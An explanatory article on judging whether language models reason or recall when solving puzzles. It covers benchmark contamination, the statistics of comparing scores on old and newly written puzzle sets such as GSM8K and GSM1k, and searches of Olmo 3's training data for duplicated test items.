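# Testing AI Reasoning with New Puzzles Whose Solutions Have Not Been Published

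## Why a correct answer to a known puzzle is weak evidence of reasoning

Researchers often use puzzles, such as riddles, logic problems and competition mathematics, to test how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reason. Puzzles are easy to mark because they usually have a definite answer. But most good puzzles are old, and their solutions are on the web, in the same text that the models learn from. A model that gets the farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage safely across the river may have worked out the crossings or reproduced one of the many published solutions, and its answer looks the same either way.

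Some researchers therefore write new puzzles and keep the solutions unpublished until the test is over. How a model arrives at its answers explains why this helps and why new wording alone does not.

### How a model learns, and what a benchmark measures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the web. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and when it is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. A passage that appears often enough in the data, such as a famous riddle with its answer, can shape the weights so that the model reproduces it almost word for word, even though the weights are not a stored collection of documents.

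Post-training is narrower than pretraining. Developers select exercises and either have the model imitate good solutions or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good attempts. For mathematics and code, they favour reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether the result is right. This is a problem for testers, because having one checkable answer makes a question useful for training as well as testing.

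A reasoning model is trained further to write out a long "chain of thought" before it answers. The Safety Report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system that didn't write out a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended it. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean.

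Whether such text amounts to reasoning is still disputed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another, and treats the science of what the models are doing as far from settled. A tester can use a more practical definition. A model reasons when it reaches an answer from the information in the puzzle, by steps that would also work on puzzles it has not seen. If it produces an answer because that answer, or a close equivalent, was in its training data, it is recalling.

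Testers usually collect their questions into a benchmark, a fixed set with a reference answer for each item, and report the share of replies that match. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to an exam in which two students both score 92%, one by working through every question and the other because they had the answer key. An examiner cannot tell the two apart from their scores. Judging a model is harder still, because outsiders can seldom inspect the data it was trained on.

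A correct answer is evidence of reasoning only if a model that reasons is more likely to give it than a model that remembers the solution. Suppose a model that can work out the river puzzle and a model that only remembers the published solution each get it right 95 times in 100. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so a right answer does not change the odds between the two explanations. Now suppose both models are given a puzzle whose answer neither has seen. If the first still succeeds 95 times in 100, while the second can only guess and succeeds 5 times in 100, a right answer multiplies the odds in favour of reasoning by 19.

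### Seeing the question and practising its type

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, their answers or close equivalents. An exact duplicate repeats the test question word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test question.

A model can also do well on a question without having seen it or an equivalent one, because it has trained on thousands of the same type. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, illustrate this with GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems. A model that has seen three such problems may need real multi-step work to solve a fourth. After 10,000, it can solve the next by completing a familiar pattern, which they liken to muscle memory. They call this kind of training "task contamination"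 and the presence of the test items themselves in the training data "test data contamination". They regard the second as more severe because it can reduce the test to memorization.

Practice of this sort may not be a fault in the test, since students also practise and nobody calls it cheating. On the definition above, a model that correctly applies a drilled method to new numbers is reasoning, provided its steps carry over to problems it has not seen. Nwadike and colleagues use "reasoning" in a stricter sense, for a search in which the solver chooses each step based on the previous one and decides for itself when to stop.

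This disagreement is partly about words, but in practice what matters is the claim the tester wants to make. Angulo and colleagues have the more useful rule, which is that earlier exposure becomes contamination when it lets a system reach its score without using the ability being tested. For example, 10,000 practice problems are fair preparation if the claim is that a model can do school word problems, but they make the test invalid if the claim is that it can work through an unfamiliar problem, even if no test question leaked.

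### Four levels of novelty

Calling a puzzle "new" is therefore too imprecise, because what matters is how much of the path to the answer was already public when the developers trained the model. Most puzzles fall into one of four levels.

| Level | What is public | Recall that this rules out | Recall that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The puzzle and its solution | None | The whole answer |
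| 2 | The puzzle only | A published solution to this puzzle | The puzzle's wording, partial results, failed attempts, the method |
| 3 | Not the puzzle, but a standard method for it | This question and its answer | The method, and worked examples of it |
| 4 | No work that supplies the method | The answer and the method | General facts and techniques |

The wolf-and-goat puzzle belongs to level 1. The richest source of level 2 problems is the work of Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left behind many unproved conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 of these open problems. Because unsolved problems have no reference answers, it requires a proof that a computer can verify.

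Most newly written puzzles are at Level 3. For example, no web page has the answer to a new river crossing puzzle with six passengers and its own list of who may not stay with whom. But textbooks explain how to list every arrangement of passengers on the two banks and search for a chain of legal moves from the starting arrangement to the final one, and that procedure solves every puzzle of this kind. Angulo and colleagues describe this as a new item on an old template.

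One example of a level 4 puzzle is a small result that a mathematician has just proved with a new kind of argument and has not yet shown to anyone. At this level, a model still draws on what it has read, as a human mathematician would, but it has no established method to follow.

The levels in the table can overlap. An open problem may belong to both level 2 and level 4 if solving it requires an unpublished idea, and nobody can be sure whether it does until someone solves it. The levels also don't measure difficulty, since a river-crossing puzzle with sixty passengers is much harder than one with six but no more novel.

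A puzzle's level also drops once its author posts the solution. A level 4 puzzle then becomes a level 1 puzzle for every model whose developers collect their data afterwards. This can happen fast. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people soon copy a new benchmark into other repositories, forums and derived datasets.

### Why outside literature matters more than new wording

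Changing the names and setting of a solved puzzle does little to disguise it from a language model, because models are good at recognising the same content in different words. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) therefore counts paraphrases, translations and even discussions of a test question as contamination, and warns that filters that look for matching strings of words miss them.

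A puzzle's wording matters less than whether its solution has been published. An Erdős problem may have had the same wording for sixty years, and every model may have read it many times, but if no one has ever written down a solution, a model has none to recall. Rewording a puzzle gives little protection against recall if its solution has already been published.

A test can be private from its first day and still have answers that a model could have seen in training. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a secret set of clinical genomics questions drawn from published case reports. A model that has read the reports can answer from them, even though no question leaked. Puzzle writers run the same risk when they start from a theorem in a journal or a trick in an old olympiad paper.

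It is hard to establish that a problem has no published solution, as the Erdős problems show. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online index of them. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that Erdős's problems are scattered over many disorganized sources, and that mathematicians have wasted effort on some that others had already solved. They write that, in practice, the label "open" means roughly that at least one professional searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one.

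After an AI system produces a proof, people therefore search the literature again for an earlier solution. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had proved Erdős Problem 728. A forum member called KoishiChan, who had previously found older solutions to problems that people had credited to AI, searched for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) cautions that nobody can prove that no earlier paper contains a solution.

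*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the community tracking AI work on these problems sorts solutions on its wiki into three groups: those for which no comparable literature has been found, those for which it was found afterwards, and those for which it was known beforehand. The first label is provisional, because someone may still find an earlier publication.

### How an answer reaches a model

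The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European Union law requires companies selling general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training content. These summaries are short and vague, but they show how many ways a known puzzle could have entered the training data.

Web pages are the most obvious way for a published puzzle to enter a model's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and material from the company's own crawler up to about May 2026, for a model placed on the EU market on 3 September. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists "math sites" among the main things its crawler collected, along with datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, where researchers often post benchmarks. Anthropic's summary also mentions physical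 texts, so a puzzle that has appeared only in a printed book may still have been in the training data.

Purchased and synthetic exercises are harder to trace. Both companies obtain private datasets from third parties, and OpenAI says its vendors also create training tasks. Both also train on text that other models generate, which for OpenAI includes examples for reasoning. An older model that has learned a puzzle could reproduce it in that text, so the puzzle could enter the new training set without a copy of the original page. A developer may also include benchmark questions on purpose to raise its leaderboard ranking.

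Puzzles can also enter training data through logged conversations. OpenAI may train on what people type into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on their privacy settings. Anthropic trains on the chats of users who allow it or who send feedback. A puzzle author who tests a secret question on a chatbot, and then tells it where it went wrong, may be adding both the question and the solution to the next version's training data.

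Finally, a model with web access can look up the answer during the test without having seen it in training. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) describes this as copying instead of reasoning. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

For any particular puzzle, an outsider usually cannot tell by which of these routes the solution reached the model. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by an Irish research group, reports that no provider names the specific websites it crawls, although the official template asks for them. Even someone who knows which page contains a solution therefore cannot look up whether a model was trained on it.

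### When recall and reasoning produce one answer together

So far recall and reasoning have appeared as rivals, and for a whole test that is a fair simplification. Within a single answer they often work together. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) takes the question of where the band Oasis played its first show. A model may not have the answer stored, and may get there by linking things it does remember: Oasis formed in Manchester, the Boardwalk was a well-known music club there, the Boardwalk put on early shows by new bands. Every link is recall and the chain is an inference. (It is also a risky one, since plenty of bands from Manchester started somewhere else.)

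Written working can also help a model retrieve a stored answer that it could not produce at once, because writing down related facts may prime its recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines this mechanism. Steps written before an answer therefore do not guarantee that the model derived the answer from them. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the final answer as a joint product of the working and direct retrieval. They also describe the possibility of "post-hoc explanation", in which the model already remembers the answer and the working merely justifies it.

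Nwadike and colleagues accept that a model's written working can be unfaithful in this way, but still want researchers to judge models more by the working than by the final answer. They propose checking that each step is valid, and changing a step that should matter to see whether the answer changes too. These checks can expose a justification that has nothing to do with the result. They are less useful for a known puzzle because the published solution generally contains the working as well as the answer, and a model can recall both.

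## What a lower score on new puzzles proves

A single answer rarely shows whether a model recalled it or worked it out, but scores on many puzzles can show more. A tester compares the model's score on old puzzles whose solutions are published with its score on new puzzles whose solutions are withheld. If the model recalls some of the old answers, it should do worse on the new set. The size of the drop gives an estimate of how much it recalled, but that estimate depends on assumptions that often fail.

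### From two scores to an estimate of recall

Let r be the chance that the model solves a puzzle by reasoning, and let m be the share of old puzzles that it answers from memory. Assume that recalled answers are always right. On the old set, the model gets the share m right by recall and has to reason about the remaining 1 − m, of which it solves a fraction r. On the new set it can only reason. So:

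old score = m + (1 − m)r

new score = r

Putting the new score in place of r in the first line and solving for m gives:

m = (old − new) / (1 − new)

For example, a model that scores 80% on the old puzzles and 70% on the new ones has m = 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. Out of 300 old puzzles, it would recall the answers to 100 and solve 140 (70%) of the other 200 by reasoning, for a total of 240, or 80%.

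The recalled share is more than three times the gap because the model would have solved 70 of those 100 recalled puzzles anyway, so only the other 30 raise its score. The gap equals m(1 − r), where m is the share of puzzles recalled and r is the share the model can solve by reasoning. The same amount of recall therefore leaves a smaller gap in a stronger model. If m is one third, the gap is 27 percentage points for a model that can solve 20% of puzzles by reasoning, and less than 2 for one that can solve 95%.

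The formula assumes that the two sets are equally hard and that the model is as likely to remember a hard puzzle as an easy one. It also treats everything that isn't recall of a specific answer as reasoning.

### When the new puzzles are harder

Suppose the model recalls nothing, solves 80% of the old puzzles by reasoning, and solves only 70% of the new ones because they are harder. The formula still gives one third. We can't distinguish this case from the worked example above using only two scores from one model. A puzzle writer who keeps only the puzzles that current models fail will cause this problem.

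A difference in difficulty between old and new puzzles may be hard to notice. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the variants, and the paper presented this as a sign of limits in their reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once the researchers controlled for this, half of the 8 changes were no longer significant. A model that makes mistakes on longer multiplications will score lower on the variants even if it never memorised the originals.

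Rewording can have a similar effect. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared original and paraphrased versions of four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, models with no known exposure to the test scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The gap was just as large in models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test, because the paraphrased endings were harder for all the models. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract the gap of a model with no known exposure before they attribute any of the drop to memory.

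Matching the two sets of puzzles for difficulty can itself introduce a bias. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains this with two piles of coins. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and picks out the fair coins that landed heads every time. These coins match the rigged ones on those ten flips, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten.

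Engstrom and colleagues found this effect in ImageNet-v2, a newly collected copy of a famous image-recognition test. Its makers had matched the new images to the old ones by how often people agreed with an image's label, using about ten people per image. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurement with 40 people per image and found 85.2% agreement for the old images and 80.7% for the new. Models had scored 11.7 points lower on the new set, but after correction only about 3.6 points of that drop were unexplained.

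The same thing can happen to a puzzle writer who tries each new puzzle on ten people and keeps those whose solve rate matches the old set. If the new puzzles were harder overall, some will be kept because their ten solvers were unusually good. Testing the kept puzzles on different people would reveal this.

### When recall leaves no gap

The formula can also give too low a figure. A model is probably most likely to remember short, famous puzzles that appear on many websites, and many of these are easy. If it recalls only puzzles it could have solved anyway, recall doesn't raise its score, and the gap is zero however many answers it recalled.

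If the old and new puzzles are equally hard, the gap between the scores directly measures the share of old puzzles that the model got right only because it remembered them. In the example with scores of 80% and 70%, that share is 10%. The total share of old puzzles whose answers the model remembered could be as low as 10%, if it remembered only puzzles it couldn't have solved, or as high as 80%, if it also remembered every puzzle it could have solved. If the model was equally likely to remember easy and hard puzzles, the total would be one third.

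An average score can hide changes in both directions, since a model may also recall a wrong answer to a puzzle it would otherwise have solved. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related problem in methods that try to suppress a contaminated model's memory. If a method leaves half the questions too easy for the model and makes the other half too hard by the same amount, the average matches a clean model's even though the results on individual questions don't. The paper proposes sampling many answers to each question to estimate the model's chance of success, then comparing that with a clean model's chance on the same question. This requires a clean copy of the model, which doesn't exist for most commercial models. Scores on old and new puzzles can't be compared question by question either, because the puzzles are different, so the tester can only compare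 averages.

### When practice raises both scores

A model that has trained on thousands of puzzles of one type will do better on both old and new examples. Suppose practice raises r from 40% to 90%, and the model also recalls a tenth of the old answers. The gap between its old and new scores is then 0.1 × 0.1, or one percentage point, and shows almost none of the improvement from practice. A small gap is therefore evidence that the model can solve new puzzles of this type, but not that it can solve unfamiliar types.

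Testers can look for the effects of narrow practice by comparing a model's score with its score on a less similar test. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) compared scores on GSM8K with scores on MathQA, a different set of mathematics questions. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored about 39 points higher on GSM8K than its MathQA score predicted. However, models could write out their working on GSM8K, while the MathQA test required a multiple-choice answer straight away. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this accounts for much of the difference. When the tests are less similar, more differences unrelated to recall can affect the comparison.

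### How many puzzles it takes

Even with perfectly matched sets, chance will produce some gap between the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score s on n independent questions as the square root of s(1 − s)/n. To get the standard error of the difference between two independent scores, the tester squares their standard errors, adds the squares and takes the square root.

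From this follows the usual formula for the number of puzzles needed in each set. Suppose the true rates are 80% and 70%. The tester wants a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would report a difference in only 5% of trials if there were none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. These two choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 of the normal distribution:

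n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

Telling a score of 80% from one of 70% takes about 290 puzzles in each set. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. With only 30 puzzles in each set, an observed gap of 10 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to 32 points. A small sample of recent puzzles, such as the one in Puzzling-Bench (covered later), can therefore support only weak conclusions.

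Detecting a gap is also easier than measuring recall. With 290 puzzles in each set and scores of exactly 80% and 70%, the 95% interval for m still runs from about 11% to 50%. The figure of 290 is also approximate. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reports that, in its contamination audits, the textbook formula was inaccurate at the sample sizes that the formula recommended.

Asking each question several times reduces the variance of a score, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Variants of one puzzle don't count as independent puzzles. On benchmarks with groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct standard error could be three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

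The statistical significance of the lower scores in *GSM-Symbolic* is disputed. The paper tested whether the 50 scores on its variants differed from the score on the 100 original questions, which it treated as exact, although a score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. *GSM-Symbolic* acknowledges a critic's objection that the test should allow for uncertainty in both sets, but replies that extensive statistical testing would add little to its main point. Długosz and colleagues take the objection further with a model that gives each original question and its variants a shared level of difficulty. The doubt about significance therefore comes from the analysis as well as from the larger numbers in the variants.

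### Why it helps to test several models

If the new set is harder, it should be harder for other models too. Suppose one model scores 80% on the old set and 70% on the new, while another scores 72% and 70%. The two are equally good at the new puzzles, so a difference in difficulty should lower their scores by about the same amount. Difficulty can therefore explain perhaps 2 points of the first model's drop, leaving 8 that need another explanation. Both models also answer the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects both. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores on individual questions vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the difference.

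Comparing models of different strengths takes more care, since a harder set may barely lower a strong model's score but greatly lower a weak one's. ConStat, the method of Dekoninck and colleagues, accounts for this by testing a group of reference models on both sets and fitting a curve that predicts the old score from the new one. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new set and 72% on the old, an apparent gap of 12 points. But the old set is much harder for the reference models, and the curve predicts that a model with 60% on the new set would get only 37% on the old. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points, the difference between 72% and 37%.

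Any such comparison is limited because it measures recall only relative to the other models. If all of them have memorised the old set to the same degree, the curve already includes the effect, and the comparison cannot reveal it. Xiao and Cheng found that 47 public models kept almost the same ranking when paraphrases replaced the original questions, with a rank correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude that contamination mostly raises all scores together. But the ranking would be just as stable if none of the models had memorised anything, so it is weak evidence about how much of any one score is recall.

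### GSM1k, a new set matched to an old one

The best-known comparison of this kind uses GSM1k, a test that Zhang, Da and colleagues built to match GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They took inspiration from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which found that models did worse on newly collected test images but ranked in almost exactly the same order.

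Human writers produced every GSM1k problem without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps, then wrote a new one with the same number of steps, using only basic arithmetic and ending in a positive whole number. Reviewers checked the problems, and other people solved them without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after this second solving and 1,375 passed a final audit. Zhang and colleagues then removed more to match the sizes of the answers in GSM8K, leaving 1,205. According to *Math*, a leaderboard page from Scale AI, which commissioned the set, 44 writers did the work in three weeks. The work cost about $180,000.

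Several checks suggested that GSM8K and GSM1k were similar. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. But with so few people, the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models whose training data is older than GSM8K and found little difference between the sets, but this is a weak check because such models can hardly do the problems, and the largest version of GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of either set.

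They then tested 63 models. The table shows the range of results for some of the model families. The gap is the GSM8K score minus the GSM1k score.

| Family | Models tested | GSM1k score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 35.7 to 65.0 | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 49.2 to 77.2 | 3.4 to 6.4 |
| Phi | 6 | 27.4 to 85.4 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 44.8 to 90.0 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | 32.9 to 85.4 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
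| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 75.0 to 92.9 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | 73.5 to 89.1 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini | 4 | 79.3 to 89.2 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The paper labels its p-values two-tailed, but they match a one-tailed test. On a two-tailed test at the 5% level, 17 of the 63 models did significantly better on the old set and 2 on the new one. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, so the overall pattern is real even if individual cases are doubtful.

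Zhang and colleagues point to the Phi and Mistral families, where nearly every model scored higher on the old problems than on the new ones. They don't conclude that these models only memorise. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved half the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

To test whether memory explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text that it has trained on. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One version of Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test the lowest probability and another version the highest, yet their gaps were similar. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with synthetic feedback on individual steps of solutions, had a gap of 7 points even though it assigned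 the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the feedback revealed correct reasoning steps but not the questions themselves. Llemma had almost no gap, although its public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. They conclude that leaked questions are only part of the explanation, and that developers may also have collected similar problems or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

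The strongest models had small gaps. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, or their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. The researchers lean towards the first because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral seems unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for just one model.

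The formula supports their caution about the second explanation. The estimate of m falls only from 20% for the smaller instruction-tuned Llama 3 model to 14% for the larger one, even though the gap falls from 6.2 points to 1.4, because the larger model would have solved most of the recalled problems anyway. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k. Given the size of the two sets, these results are compatible with any value of m from zero to about 27%. They are therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4o had not memorised the old problems, though they are good evidence that it could do new school arithmetic.

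### What later work found

The largest gaps shrank between the first and final versions of the paper. Zhang and colleagues first reported drops of up to 13 points, and almost 10 for Phi-3. In the final version, the largest drop was 8 points, and no Phi-3 model lost more than 4.4. Between the two versions, they raised the limit on answer length after noticing that it cut some models off before they finished their working. The marking method can also change scores. The automatic marker took the last number in a reply as the answer, and gave Claude 3 Opus 82.4% on GSM1k. Scale AI reports that the same model got 95.2% when people picked out the final answers for the leaderboard. Such faults leave the gap unchanged only if they affect both sets of problems equally.

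In the same month that the first version of GSM1k appeared, Dekoninck and colleagues objected that it had no statistical test and that slight differences between the sets might explain part of the gaps. The final version includes a test for each model, but a test of whether two scores differ can't rule out a difference in difficulty as the cause. Their own method used new problems written by GPT-4 Turbo and corrected for difficulty. It estimated that Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K was inflated by about 8 points, while GSM1k shows a gap of 2.7. It did not flag Phi-2, which has one of the larger gaps on GSM1k. Both methods indicate that some models had inflated scores, but the result for any one model may depend on which new problems the tester used.

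Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, calls GSM1k a "commissioned twin" and proposes a stricter standard for such twins. Nobody should be able to tell better than chance, from the text alone, whether a question came from the original set or the twin. GSM1k came close to meeting this standard with human judges. Braun would also train a classifier on the questions' surface features, since it may detect differences in style that people miss but a model might respond to.

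*Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the SDAR-Chat models scored 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and presents this as a sign of memorisation. It also says the GSM1k problems could not have appeared in existing training data. That claim is too strong, because Zhang and colleagues had sent the problems to the developers of closed models to test those models, and had promised to publish the full set by June 2025.

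The comparison had stopped being useful for the best models before then. When Scale AI retired its leaderboard in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the top with 96.6%. A model that solves 96.6% of new problems would score only 3.4 points higher on GSM8K even if it had memorized every answer.

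## Experiments that train on test puzzles, and searches of training data

A tester who compares scores has to guess what the model saw in training. Researchers can avoid guessing by searching a model's training data, if its developers have published it, or by training a model on test puzzles and measuring how its score changes. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did both in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They used Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 with its training data.

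### Searching the data of an open model

Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model to find reworded duplicates as well as exact ones. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each test item with all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 350 million texts in total. Each comparison gives a similarity score of at most 1. Fewer than 1% of the pairs scoring below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of the pairs scoring above 0.8.

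Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged which pairs, in samples of the most similar ones, were exact or semantic duplicates. The researchers checked its judgments against their own labels on about 20 pairs of each kind. On competition programming problems, the model missed 30% of the pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, but it never mistook an unrelated pair for a duplicate. On easier programming tasks, it wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. That rate is low for a single pair, but the model has many chances to make this mistake when a search checks many candidates for each task.

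### Half of a logic-puzzle test in the training data

ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and keeps which pet. According to *ZebraLogic* (2025), a program generated its 1,000 puzzles, 40 in each of 25 grid sizes. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the ten closest training texts for every puzzle and found at least 49.5% of the test set word for word, with solutions, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. For grids of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

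Nothing in the developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), indicated the problem. Its list of sources for the reinforcement-learning data includes no collection of logic-grid puzzles. The report also describes a filter that removes any item of post-training data containing at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one). A word-for-word copy contains all of them, so the filter should have caught these puzzles. Presumably the team did not run the filter properly on this part of the data, or one of its exceptions for generic phrases let the puzzles through.

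The copies raised the score less than one might expect. The smaller chat version of Olmo 3 scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before reinforcement learning and 32.9% after it. Even if all of its roughly 329 correct answers were to duplicated puzzles, it would still have gotten about 166 of the 495 duplicates wrong. *LeakScale* (2026) points out that an example can appear in training without changing what a model does, and argues that researchers should measure the change in score instead of counting overlaps.

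The training method probably explains part of this. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts without showing it the reference answer. Olmo 3's version also drops any puzzle if all attempts at it earn the same reward, so the model learned nothing from puzzles it failed every time.

Spiesberger and colleagues think the 4.5-point rise is likely due to the duplicates, but it could also reflect general improvement in the model. The same stage of training raised the model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 20.4% to 32.5%. The previous stage added 10.4 points on ZebraLogic, although the researchers found no ZebraLogic duplicates in that stage's data. Determining which explanation is right would require a second training run without the duplicates.

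Olmo 3 had also trained on this kind of task, since the fine-tuning data for its chat model included about 160,000 logic-puzzle prompts. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) suggests how much such training can help without any leaked questions. Its system of two linked language models trained on freshly generated logic-grid puzzles, 10,000 in each of 40 rounds. The system then solved 93.2% of new puzzles from the same generator but only 64.7% of ZebraLogic, which uses different formatting and categories. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, but much of the skill seems to have been specific to that generator's puzzles.

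### Reworded duplicates and the filters that miss them

Spiesberger and colleagues also searched training data for duplicates of problems from two programming benchmarks, MBPP, which has short tasks for beginners, and CodeForces, which has contest problems. For 90% of MBPP tasks, the closest training text was a semantic duplicate, and a wider search found one for every task. For CodeForces, the closest text was a duplicate for 28% of problems, but the 100 closest texts included at least one duplicate for about three quarters of problems.

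These figures depend heavily on what counts as a duplicate. In one MBPP task, the goal is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In the matching training text, the goal is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two tasks are the same, and the same short program solves both. Recognizing this takes some reasoning.

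Of 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, 63% had the same algorithm behind a different problem statement. About a quarter were near-verbatim restatements or paraphrases in the same language. The judge's final instructions for CodeForces were also fairly loose, since a training problem counted if it gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem. So the three quarters include a lot of material that a contest coach would consider normal preparation.

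Developers try to remove test questions from their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every method the developers named compares strings of text. Most look for shared sequences of 10 to 20 tokens. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a filter for meaning, and it did not describe how the filter worked.

When the researchers ran standard filters on the duplicates they had confirmed, none removed more than 6.5% of them. A filter that compares text cannot match the task about binary strings with the one about sums. For MBPP, the figure is also low partly because the Olmo team used a version of MBPP as a test and had already filtered its post-training data against its tests, so the remaining duplicates were mostly ones that this kind of filter misses. Filtering by meaning may be feasible, though. The researchers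 trained two small models to recognise duplicates, and on held-out pairs these found 84% of the duplicates the AI judge had labelled for CodeForces and 89% for MBPP.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To find out whether duplicates change scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half of each, using worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on both halves. If the model only recalled answers, it would improve only on the half it had seen.

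On ZebraLogic, training on exact duplicates of half the puzzles raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.4% on that half (11.5 points) and to 43.4% on the unseen half (6.5 points). The gain on unseen puzzles was more than half as large as the gain on seen ones. But the reinforcement-learning data already contained about half of the benchmark, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model, and the extra training may have made them easier to recall.

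Training on reworded puzzles gave almost no benefit. The researchers paraphrased the seen puzzles but kept every name and solution the same. After training on these, the model solved 39.2% of the original seen puzzles and 36.2% of the unseen ones, both close to its accuracy before training. When they also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories, for example turning colours into shapes, accuracy fell to about 28% on both halves. They tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the training puzzles and their worked solutions too different in style from the test.

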